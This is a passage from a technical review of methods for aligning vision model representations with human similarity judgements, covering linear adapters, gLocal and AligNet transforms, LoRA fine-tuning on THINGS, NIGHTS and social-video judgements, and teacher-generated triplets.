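| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The reweighting still helps on new photographs in every set, but much of the apparent gain disappears. About three fifths of the gain remains for animals and only a quarter for automobiles.

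Weights from one set also transferred badly to the others. Animal weights explained 2% of the variance for furniture, where the raw features explained 19%. Training on all six sets at once doubled the explained variance from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar success when they trained on five sets and predicted the sixth, with scores from 0.53 to 0.63. Those scores are hard to interpret because the one for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the fit from training on fruits themselves and higher than the reliability of the human ratings (0.57).

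A behavioural experiment gives better evidence that the weights carry over within a domain. The researchers applied the weights to 120 new photographs per set, grouped them by the resulting similarities, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People sorted the photographs more accurately when the groups came from the reweighted features than when they came from the raw features.

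### Why the split has to be by object

In their 2022 comparison of vision models, Muttenthaler and colleagues used what they called a linear probe, which replaces the list of weights with a full square matrix $W$. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the similarity of two photographs is $S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$. For a model with 768 features, the matrix has 589,824 weights, and for one with 1,152 features it has 1.3 million, or more than 700 for every photograph in the THINGS judgements.

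With that many weights, the choice of test matters even more than it did for Peterson and colleagues. Testing whether the adapter can place photographs that nobody has judged requires holding out whole objects. As with VICE, a good score on new triplets of familiar photographs would not show that it can.

The 2022 study therefore assigned two thirds of the 1,854 objects to training and one third to testing, and kept a triplet only if all three objects were in the same set. A triplet had a $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, chance of falling entirely in the training set and a $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%, chance of falling entirely in the test set. Of the 1.46 million responses then available, this split kept about 433,000 for training and 54,000 for testing, and left the other two thirds of the responses unused. Training on three quarters of the objects would have kept 616,000 triplets for training but only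 23,000 for testing.

Under this test, the probes on image-and-text models and on a very large classifier all reached between 60% and 61.5%. The image-and-text models were pretrained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so more pretraining data did not seem to help much. The matrices were trained only on THINGS, but they also raised agreement with the two older datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen.

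This is good evidence that a linear adapter generalises to new objects. But the held-out objects still come from the same collection and the triplets are random, so the score mostly reflects how well the adapter orders broad categories.

### What the penalty preserves

The linear probe minimises the loss on human answers plus a penalty on the size of the matrix:

$$\min_W \; L_{\text{human}}(W) + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

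$L_{\text{human}}$ is the average negative log probability of the human choices, and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The penalty limits overfitting, but it pulls every entry towards zero, including those that carry information the human choices don't cover.

Suppose a representation has two features. The first is high for animals and low for everything else, and the second distinguishes two warbler species, whose vectors are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Two warblers never appear together in THINGS, so the second feature does little to help predict the human answers. The penalty shrinks its weight to almost zero, and both warblers end up at nearly the same point.

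Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, called this the naive transform and compared it with two alternatives. (All three versions also add a trained constant vector $b$ to the output, which the formulas here leave out.) The global transform changes only the penalty:

$$\min_W \; L_{\text{human}}(W) + \lambda\|W - cI\|_F^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} W_{jj}$$

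$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $p$ is the number of features. The value of $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries, which minimizes the penalty. Multiplying by $cI$ scales all vectors equally, so cosine similarities stay the same. As $\lambda$ grows, the global transform approaches the original representation, whereas the naive transform approaches zero, where all three answers to every triplet are equally likely. In the warbler example, the new penalty pulls the weight of the second feature towards that of the first, and the two birds stay apart.

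The gLocal transform adds a term that protects each image's neighbourhood directly. For every ImageNet training photograph $i$, it turns the cosine similarities to the other photographs into probabilities:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}$$

With a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on the closest neighbours. The local loss compares the probabilities before the transform, $\sigma^*$, with those after it, $\sigma^\dagger$:

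$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma^*_{ij}\log\sigma^\dagger_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the number of photographs. The full objective is $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{human}} + \alpha L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\|W-cI\|_F^2$. The local term needs no human judgements, so it can draw on more than a million photographs instead of 1,854.

To measure the damage, the researchers found the nearest neighbour of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in CLIP ViT-L's representation, then checked whether it was still the nearest after each transform. The naive transform preserved the nearest neighbour for only 12.2% of images, compared with 73.7% for the global transform and 76.3% for gLocal. Most of the improvement therefore came from the changed penalty, with the local loss adding only 2.6 percentage points.

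The two transforms raised accuracy on THINGS almost equally, from 46.71% to 60.13% with the naive transform and to 60.05% with gLocal, but they had very different effects on other tasks. The table shows averages over several datasets for three versions of CLIP, one trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. In five-shot classification, a simple classifier learns each class from five labelled images. In anomaly detection, the system is given normal images of one class and flags images that lie far from them. An anomaly-detection score of 100 means that every anomaly ranks above every normal image, and 50 is chance.

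| Model | Five-shot: original | naive | gLocal | Anomaly: original | naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 53.05 | 41.20 | 55.01 | 89.65 | 90.75 | 91.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B) | 71.10 | 50.71 | 72.27 | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |

The naive transform lowers five-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points. A classifier needs very large weights to recover a feature that the matrix has shrunk almost to nothing, and with five examples per class its regularisation discourages such weights, even though it could in principle undo any invertible matrix. Anomaly detection depends more on keeping different classes far apart, which may be why the naive transform improves it for two of the three models.

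gLocal improves both averages for all three models, but its gains are largest where broad categories matter. For CLIP ViT-L, accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94% on Entity-13, a test in which the classifier has to recognise 13 broad groups from subclasses it hasn't seen. It rose by less than a point on CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes, and on a set of textures. The two CLIP models trained on LAION data lost between half a point and about one point on those two datasets. Some fine structure still suffers, then, though far less than under the naive transform.

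Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that gLocal resembled the naive transform along the ten directions in which images vary most, but stayed closer to the original model along the remaining 758. They trained the transform on altered triplets, in which the recorded answer was always one that the person had not chosen. This either changed nothing or substantially worsened performance on the other tasks, so the benefit depends on which answers people gave.

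### Soft labels in place of single answers

A better penalty does not deal with the noise in THINGS, where most triplets have only one person's answer. For AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept the global penalty, left out the local loss and replaced each recorded choice with probabilities from VICE. They call this uncertainty distillation:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^*_s\log\frac{p^*_s}{q_s} \;+\; \lambda\|W-cI\|_F^2$$

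For triplet $s$, VICE gives the three pairs the probabilities $p^*_s$, and the adapter gives them $q_s$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more.

For a triplet of a lizard, a fish and a fern, VICE might give a probability of 0.67 that the fern is the odd one out, 0.24 that the fish is and 0.09 that the lizard is. If the one person who saw this triplet picked the lizard, ordinary training would move the representations of the fish and the fern closer together. With soft labels, the adapter is trained to match VICE's probabilities, whatever that person picked. VICE can supply these probabilities because it pools the answers to all the triplets in which these objects appear.

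Soft labels reduce noise but add no photographs, since VICE has coordinates only for the 1,854 it was fitted to. They also carry over any errors in those coordinates. They seem to have little effect on accuracy. AligNet's teacher, a linear adapter trained on soft labels on top of the 1,152-dimensional SigLIP So400m, scores 61.7% on THINGS, while the best probes of 2022, trained on single human answers and using other models, reached 61.5%. Soft labels should improve the adapter's confidence more clearly, because the loss favours less confident predictions where people disagree.

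### The frozen model sets the limit

Uncertainty distillation gives very different results on different networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that it raises SigLIP ViT-B from 43.20% to 61.53% on THINGS, a point below the AligNet student built on the same model. It raises the supervised ViT-B only from 34.92% to 45.47%, which is lower than DINOv2 scores with no adapter. Both networks are the same size and use the same human data, so the difference must come mainly from what their representations contain.

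A linear map can only stretch, shrink, rotate and combine existing directions, so two photographs with the same vector will still have the same vector afterwards. Even when the vectors differ, the distinction people care about may not be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose two animals have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two plants have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A matrix can bring the animals together by subtracting one feature from the other, but this sends the plants to opposite sides, with both animals exactly between them. Each plant is then closer to the animals than to the other plant. No matrix can form two tight, separate groups here, because the groups have the same average position. The product of the two features would separate them, since it is 1 for animals and −1 for plants, but computing it takes a nonlinear step. A linear adapter can therefore strengthen structure that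 has little influence on distances, but it cannot create structure that the model's output lacks.

Two earlier results fit this explanation. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict VICE's dimensions from network features. For most models, the features explained over 70% of the variance in the most important dimensions, but less of the variance in less important ones. In the 2023 study, the gLocal transform helped networks trained only on ImageNet much less than it helped CLIP. It improved their recognition of broad groups but barely affected the other few-shot tasks and did not improve anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organise objects.

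Training on class labels cannot be the whole reason for ViT-B's low score, though. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) fitted adapters to 20 vision models, 11 of them image classifiers, and tested them on new objects. With a full matrix, the classifiers reached between 50.67% and 59.27%, all above ViT-B's 45.47%. The study also varied the size of the adapter, and the table shows accuracy on THINGS, in percent, for five of the models.

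| Model | No adapter | One weight per feature | 30-column matrix | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.84 | 55.77 | 59.41 | 59.59 |
| ViT-L (classifier) | 53.70 | 55.58 | 59.37 | 59.27 |
| DINOv2 L | 41.27 | 52.82 | 57.21 | 56.45 |
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 45.68 | 50.80 | 55.84 | 55.62 |
| EfficientNet B7 (classifier) | 40.88 | 46.01 | 52.81 | 52.49 |

Mixing features helps: for every model, a matrix with 30 columns beats weighting each feature separately. But the full matrix adds nothing on average. The 30-column version did better for 16 of the 20 models, even though it has far fewer weights (about 31,000 versus more than a million for a network with 1,024 features). The human answers seem to determine only a few dozen directions. The transform's effect on the other directions depends on the penalty, which explains how the naive and gLocal transforms can score alike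 on THINGS but so differently elsewhere. A 30-column matrix would still be a poor choice for image search, because it discards everything about an image that its 30 numbers don't capture.

### Different models become hard to tell apart

A high adapter score may not mean that the frozen model organises objects as people do. Avitan and Golan tested this by simulation. They fitted a full matrix to each of the 20 models using 4.5 million THINGS judgements, and adjusted the temperature so that the simulated answers varied as much as people's do. They then took one model at a time, drew artificial answers from its probabilities, and fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch. If adapter scores identify the underlying representation, the model that produced the answers should predict new ones best.

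With a few thousand training triplets, the model that had produced the answers came first in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% for guessing. It came first in under half with 100,000 triplets and in under 80% with 4.2 million. Each dataset size had 600 simulations, so chance can't explain the shortfall. Giving every model the same number of features made no difference, and adding ten more models lowered the rate to about 70%. The errors were also systematic, with CLIP ResNet-50 often coming first when another model had produced the answers.

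The cause appears to be the flexibility of the matrix. Fitting moved all the models towards a common arrangement of the objects, close to that of VICE, and the models that moved furthest were the hardest to identify. More restricted adapters made identification easier but predicted human answers less well.

This matters for conclusions about the networks themselves, but hardly matters to someone who wants an adapter that predicts human judgements, because a good prediction is useful whichever network it comes from. A half-point difference between two adapted models is weak evidence of which one is more human-like inside, but the 16-point gap between SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B is much too large to dismiss this way.

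### Letting the adapter depend on context

All these adapters give two photographs the same similarity whatever other pictures are shown, but people's judgements can depend on those other pictures. Given photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, a model that ignores context may pair the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles. A person who also sees a picture of a deer may instead pair the dog with the horse.

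*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, published in April 2026, adds this effect to a linear adapter. It first applies an ordinary matrix and constant to each image and scales the result to length 1, which gives $\tilde x_i$. A second trained layer then turns the context image $c$ into a matrix $B_c$ with 16 or 32 rows, and the similarity becomes

$$s_{ij|c} = (B_c\tilde x_i)^\top(B_c\tilde x_j)$$

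The context image determines a small set of directions along which to compare the others. Penalties keep both steps close to the original representation.

The judgements come from an existing dataset in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each screen into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one unchosen image, which counts as the odd one out. The query counts as the context. The researchers used about a million trials for training and 126,000 for testing. In the table, "Aligned" means the AligNet version of each network, and the numbers are accuracies in percent.

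| Frozen model | No adapter | Ordinary adapter | Context-dependent adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context improves the ordinary adapter by about 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Part of this gain comes from the task's design. People chose images by their similarity to the query, so a model that isn't given the query lacks the information that determined the answer. The improvement would probably be smaller on THINGS, where people saw only the three images.

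The test is also easier than the object split because the researchers separated training from test data by trial. The million trials were drawn from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so nearly every test image had probably appeared in training. The layer that produces $B_c$ has between 9 and 19 million weights, at least 16 times as many as the ordinary adapter, so a test on new images would be useful.

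These data suggest that the supervised ViT's low score is not due to a shortage of training photographs. Its ordinary adapter could learn from far more photographs than THINGS provides, but it reached only 46.0%, close to the 45.47% on THINGS. Even with context, it reached only 53.9%. The AligNet version of the network, whose inner layers changed during fine-tuning, scored 57.9% without any adapter.

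## Can the inside of a network be changed with human data alone?

Researchers have changed the inner layers of vision models with fewer than 25,000 labelled triplets and no teacher model, and the improvements carried over to images and videos outside the training data. But they kept the changes small, and some models still became worse at ordinary image classification.

The main limit of a linear adapter is that it can only rearrange what the network's output already contains. Changing an inner layer removes this limit because it alters the input to the network's own nonlinear steps, which can then compute new combinations of features, such as the product that separated the animals from the plants in the earlier example.

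### Changing a layer with two thin matrices

A vision transformer consists mostly of layers that multiply their input by a large weight matrix $W$. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every such matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, keeps $W$ fixed and adds a trained correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $A$ has $r$ rows and 768 columns, and $B$ has 768 rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. At rank 8, $A$ reduces the 768 inputs to eight numbers and $B$ expands those eight into 768 outputs. Together the two matrices have 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288 entries, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$.

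$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original network. The correction can respond to only eight directions in the layer's input and shift the output along only eight. But the formula doesn't limit the size of the shift, so a low-rank change can still do a lot of damage.

### How much can a low-rank change store?

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared full fine-tuning of language models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. High ranks learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low ranks did too at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, which suggests that the adapter had reached its capacity. Baseten (2025) found the same pattern on a clinical note-writing task, where ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples but rank 8 and above did not.

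Adapters on the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, did worse than adapters on the other large layers, even with about the same number of parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at a single rate can be misleading.

Thinking Machines estimate how much an adapter can hold by citing earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. Human judgements contain little information by this standard. So does the feedback in reinforcement learning, where a model learns only whether each attempt succeeded, which is about one bit. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, while 320,000 attempts supply at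 most 320,000 bits.

By the same calculation, the rank-16 adapters in the vision studies below could store the positions of all 1,854 THINGS photographs, but not the noise in the individual answers. The adapters change about 0.67% of a network's parameters, or roughly 580,000 in a ViT-B, which gives them room for about 1.15 million bits. The positions take about 284,000 bits, with 66 coordinates per photograph and five allowed values per coordinate. If a third of answers differ from the most common choice, each answer contains about 1.24 bits of noise that don't reflect people in general, or 5.8 million bits across 4.7 million answers. The whole network has room for about 170 million bits, so it could store both.

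On this estimate, LoRA should stop a network from memorising most of the noise in THINGS, but not from memorising where each photograph belongs. The estimate is rough because the two-bit figure is for language models trained for a very long time.

### Does a smaller change mean less forgetting?

*LoRA*'s reputation for protecting earlier skills comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which tracked language models' general skills while they learned code or mathematics. After instruction training on code, the score for earlier skills was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. In mathematics, models trained with LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as those trained with full fine-tuning (scores of 0.567 and 0.559). The models forgot least when trained on a mathematical text collection made up mostly of ordinary English sentences, so forgetting seems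 to depend on how unfamiliar the new data are as well as on the method.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a wider gap after training BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. The LoRA model may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less in the first place.

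*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning can offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. The 2024 study compared the methods at the learning rate that worked best for the new task. With a lower rate and the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) as in pretraining, full fine-tuning of GPT-2 generally learned more and forgot less than LoRA. This makes it harder to blame the THINGS failure on full fine-tuning itself, although Muttenthaler and colleagues tried many learning rates in that experiment.

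Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods also produce weight matrices with very different structures. Two networks that score equally on the new task may therefore behave differently on others.

Another approach is to leave every parameter trainable and penalise unwanted changes. In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the whole SigLIP image encoder on photographs of products sold online, then tested it on photographs of food. They trained on class labels, not similarity judgements, but their comparison of two penalties is directly relevant to the THINGS runs.

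The first was the penalty on parameter changes that AligNet also uses. At moderate strength it prevented overfitting to the products. But performance on food dropped quickly at every strength that still allowed the network to learn. The second penalty was on changes to the representations of $m$ generic ImageNet photographs:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\|f_{\text{new}}(x_j) - f_{\text{old}}(x_j)\right\|^2$$

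When strong enough, this penalty kept performance on food almost constant, but the network then learned less about products. The difference makes sense because small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the output, and only the second penalty measures the output.

This could help with human judgements, but keeping every ImageNet photograph in place would be too strict, because alignment has to move the lizards away from the ferns. The local loss in the gLocal transform preserves only each photograph's nearest neighbours, so a version of it for the whole network might keep fine structure while allowing broad categories to move.

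The number of trainable parameters is also a poor predictor of forgetting. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 49.5 million parameters between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, using 1,000 examples for each of several visual tasks. Accuracy on the trained task rose by 6 to 30 points, while pooled accuracy on the other 13 tasks in the benchmark changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. One might have expected a connector with almost 50,000 parameters per example to do much worse, although the researchers ran each task only once.

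### DreamSim and the NIGHTS judgements

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models on NIGHTS, a dataset that differs from THINGS in almost every respect. They used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets. The images in each triplet show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. Participants chose which of two images was more similar to the third. Over ten rounds, the researchers discarded triplets on which people disagreed, which left 20,019 triplets with an average of seven unanimous votes each. They paid participants about $4,780 in total.

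NIGHTS has far fewer judgements than THINGS but about 60,000 images, because each triplet has its own three. A random split of the triplets therefore also separates the training images from the test images, so memorising the positions of the training images doesn't help on the test. The researchers kept only unanimous answers, which leaves very little noise but also makes the test easier. Guessing gives 50% and the ceiling is close to 100%, so the scores are not comparable to those on THINGS.

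The loss compares two cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity). If $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance from the reference image to the one people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the other, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}}))$$

Once the chosen image is closer by 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The softmax loss used for THINGS never reaches zero, so every triplet continues to affect training.

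Fu and colleagues compared rank-16 LoRA to training a head, a small nonlinear network on top of the frozen model's output. The table shows percentage agreement with people on the test triplets. The ensemble joins the outputs of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. MAE is a model trained to fill in missing parts of images.

| Model | Untuned | Head only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
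| MAE | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP | 83.1 | 87.3 | 93.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| DINO | 90.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| Ensemble (DreamSim) | 90.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

LoRA did better than the head on every model. Having more parameters doesn't explain this, since for DINO LoRA trains roughly 580,000 weights and the head has about 790,000. Changing the inner layers also made the choice of starting model matter less in some cases. CLIP started 7 points behind DINO and was still almost 4 points behind with a head, but less than a point behind with LoRA.

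Fu and colleagues also say that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, but they give no figures. Figures would have been useful because this comparison is the most relevant to the THINGS failure.

Training on NIGHTS also lowered agreement with the THINGS judgements. The models became more human-like at comparing the appearance of similar scenes but less so at comparing different kinds of object. A high score on one set of human judgements therefore doesn't show that a representation is more human-aligned in general.

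### Which judgements help with other tasks?

*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested what else changes when a model learns from NIGHTS. It applied rank-16 LoRA to several vision models and compared each with its original version. The tuned models counted objects more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons, estimated depth better in 27 of 36 and divided images into labelled regions better in 16 of 20. They were also better at finding the same item of clothing in a different photograph. One of the models, SynCLR, had already learned from generated images, so familiarity with such images probably doesn't explain the gains.

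Classification of natural photographs mostly became worse. NIGHTS training brings similar-looking images together, which is unhelpful when they belong to different classes. So these models still showed some forgetting, in the same kind of skill that declined after direct training on THINGS.

The study then replaced NIGHTS with three other datasets, keeping the number of triplets at 13,900 and all training settings the same. Triplets from THINGS made counting and clothing retrieval worse overall. Judgements of small image patches with blur, colour changes and similar distortions had little effect. Artificial triplets made from ImageNet labels, with two images from one class and one from another, also had little effect.

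This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between THINGS and a more successful dataset. Neither LoRA nor the loss that stops at a fixed margin prevented the harm from THINGS. But counting and clothing retrieval depend on details that THINGS judgements barely cover. The same judgements can still help a model recognise broad categories, as in the experiments with linear adapters.

Even with NIGHTS, training for too long reduced the benefit. Clothing retrieval improved early in training but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original model's level. At 16 triplets per step, 1,000 steps is little more than one pass through the data.

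### Social similarity from 200 video clips

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used even fewer items. They showed 245 people triplets of three-second clips of two people interacting, and asked which clip was the odd one out based on what the people were doing. They trained on 24,096 judgements of 200 clips and tested on 50 other clips.

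Behavioural geometric supervision applies rank-16 LoRA with two losses. The first resembles DreamSim's and uses individual answers, requiring the two clips that a person paired to be closer together than either is to the odd one out, by a margin of 0.2. The second is computed over 24 clips at once and rewards correlation between the model's distances and human distances, which draw on answers pooled over many triplets. It is applied only six times in each pass through the data.

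The results are squared rank correlations ($R^2$) between model and human similarities on the 50 test clips. V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B, a video model with about 86 million parameters, improved from 0.058 to 0.165, or 78% of the noise ceiling of 0.213. TimeSformer, a video model trained to classify actions, improved from 0.102 to 0.162, and CLIP improved from 0.127 to 0.156.

As a control, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way on similarities computed from captions of the clips. This version reached only 0.123, so the human judgements provided something the captions did not. Fine-tuning on the human judgements also helped with cartoon-like scenes in which geometric shapes chase, help or hinder each other. A simple classifier trained on the model's representations of 400 such scenes identified the type of interaction in 81% of 100 new ones, up from 55% before fine-tuning.

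On UCF101, a standard set of videos showing 101 actions, V-JEPA 2.1's action recognition accuracy rose from 78.17% to 80.31%, while TimeSformer's barely changed, from 95.75% to 95.70%. This test is a weaker check on forgetting than one-shot classification because it trains a new classifier on thousands of labelled videos, which may be enough to recover distinctions that have weakened in the representation.

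### Adapting to one person

With even less data, it may be better to freeze the network and only reweight its features. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted DreamSim separately to eight people, each of whom had arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. They froze DreamSim and gave each of its 1,792 features a weight $w_k$, much as Peterson and colleagues had done with VGG. A penalty proportional to $\sum_k (w_k - 1)^2$ kept the weights close to 1, the value that leaves the model unchanged.

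The researchers fitted the weights to 80 photographs and tested them on pairs of the other 20, repeating this with different splits. The average rank correlation with each person's own judgements rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and the correlation rose for all eight people. It is still weak, and without a noise ceiling for each person, it is unclear how much higher any model could raise it.

The 80 training photographs form 3,160 pairs, fewer than two per weight, so the fit depends heavily on the penalty and on what DreamSim had already learned from other people's judgements. Chong and colleagues then used each personalised model to estimate similarities among about 9,000 more photographs, and used those estimates to train models of that person's brain responses. The resulting representations correlated with the person's judgements at 0.377, compared with 0.287 when the estimates came from the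 general DreamSim model.

### Why did these runs avoid the THINGS failure?

The runs that changed inner layers differ in several ways at once:

| Training data | Images or clips | Human answers | What could change | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, direct training | 1,854 | one per triplet | all parameters | one-shot classification almost always worse |
| THINGS, Sundaram and colleagues | at most 1,854 | one per triplet | LoRA, rank 16 | counting and retrieval worse |
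| NIGHTS, Sundaram and colleagues | about 41,700 | at least six, unanimous | LoRA, rank 16 | counting and retrieval better, natural-image classification mostly worse |
| Social videos, Garcia and Isik | 200 | often conflicting | LoRA, rank 16 | action recognition preserved |

A shortage of images cannot be the whole explanation, since 200 clips were enough for Garcia and Isik's models to improve on new clips. But scenes of two people interacting are a much narrower subject than all nameable objects, so 200 clips may cover those scenes better than 1,854 photographs cover the objects. None of these studies varied only the number of images.

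Restricting capacity is not enough either, since training on THINGS did harm even with LoRA. Where LoRA succeeded, it still left room for memorisation. The 13,900 NIGHTS answers contain at most 13,900 bits and the video answers about 38,000, far less than a rank-16 adapter could store. If LoRA helped, it was probably because the changes it can most easily make affect many images at once. Fu and colleagues' remark about full fine-tuning supports this, but only weakly, because they give no figures.

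The choice of loss seems to matter less. Sundaram and colleagues used the same loss for THINGS and NIGHTS. In the video study, both losses together gave an $R^2$ of 0.165 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.216). The first loss alone gave 0.158, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the second alone did worse, at 0.131.

The type of judgement is the best-supported explanation, because Sundaram and colleagues changed the dataset and kept the rest of the training the same. But THINGS and NIGHTS also differed in their number of images and their noise. The artificial ImageNet triplets only partly separate these factors. They offered plenty of images and consistent labels but brought no clear benefit, so these two advantages alone don't explain the gains from NIGHTS, though they may explain the lack of harm. However, the models could already tell most ImageNet classes apart, and a triplet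 that meets the margin has no effect on training, so the ImageNet triplets may have changed the models very little.

The type of judgement can explain which other skills improve or decline, but not why training directly on THINGS produced low agreement with THINGS. Memorised noise remains a plausible cause. Training on THINGS with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, while holding out whole objects, could test this. If noise is the main problem, low ranks should bring accuracy on new triplets of photographs seen in training close to the ceiling. If the main problem is too few photographs, accuracy on the held-out objects should stay low at every rank.

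## How does a teacher model turn a few judgements into millions?

AligNet fits a small adapter to the human judgements in THINGS, uses the adapted model to judge ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trains student networks on those judgements. The students learn from 1.28 million photographs instead of 1,854, and training can change all of their parameters.

### The finished teacher

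The teacher is SigLIP So400m with a linear adapter on its output. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose SigLIP because it was the strongest image-and-text model on standard vision benchmarks at the time, and such models had matched human judgements well in earlier comparisons. They froze SigLIP's parameters. The adapter is a 1,152 × 1,152 matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, about 1.33 million numbers. They trained it by uncertainty distillation, with soft labels averaged over 50 random draws from VICE's estimated coordinates.

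The adapter raises accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.70%. Guessing gives 33.33% and the ceiling is 66.67%, so the share of the available distance that the teacher covers is

$$\frac{61.70 - 33.33}{66.67 - 33.33} \approx 0.85$$

Without the adapter, the share is 0.33. Unlike VICE, the teacher can process photographs outside the 1,854, so it can produce judgements where no human data exist.

### Choosing the triplets

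Muttenthaler and colleagues first computed an adapted vector $z' = Wz + b$ for each of the 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet's training set, where $z$ is SigLIP's original vector. They then grouped these vectors with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. They chose $k = 500$ using the elbow criterion, which means increasing $k$ until adding more clusters barely makes them tighter.

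They call the clusters superordinate categories, a term that usually refers to groups as broad as animals or vehicles. But with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 500 clusters, the average cluster would cover only about two classes, so many are probably closer to "small terriers" than to "animals".

Each triplet consists of two different photographs drawn at random from one cluster and a third drawn from another. THINGS instead draws all three at random. If the 500 clusters were equally large, only 0.6% of random triplets would contain two photographs from the same cluster, so a student would rarely have to compare similar things. Random triplets also produced clearly worse students. Grouping photographs by ImageNet's class labels worked as well as clustering them, but clustering needs no labels, so the same procedure could run on any collection of photographs.

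ImageNet's photographs can form about 350 quadrillion triplets, but Muttenthaler and colleagues used ten million because more did not improve the students on other tasks. Each photograph appears in about 23 triplets on average, compared with about 7,600 in THINGS. AligNet has far more photographs and compares each one far less often, which should favour learning a general rule over storing each photograph's position.

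### Labelling them

For each triplet, a softmax with a temperature of 1 turns the teacher's three dot products into a soft label. In the earlier example, the similarities are 2 for lizard and fish, 1 for lizard and fern, and 0 for fish and fern, so the soft label is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The clusters determine only which photographs appear together in a triplet, not which one is labelled the odd one out. The odd one out will usually be the photograph from the other cluster, but not always. K-means groups photographs by the straight-line distance between their vectors, whereas the label depends on dot products, which also grow with the lengths of the vectors. Two photographs from different clusters can therefore be the most similar pair in a triplet if their vectors are long.

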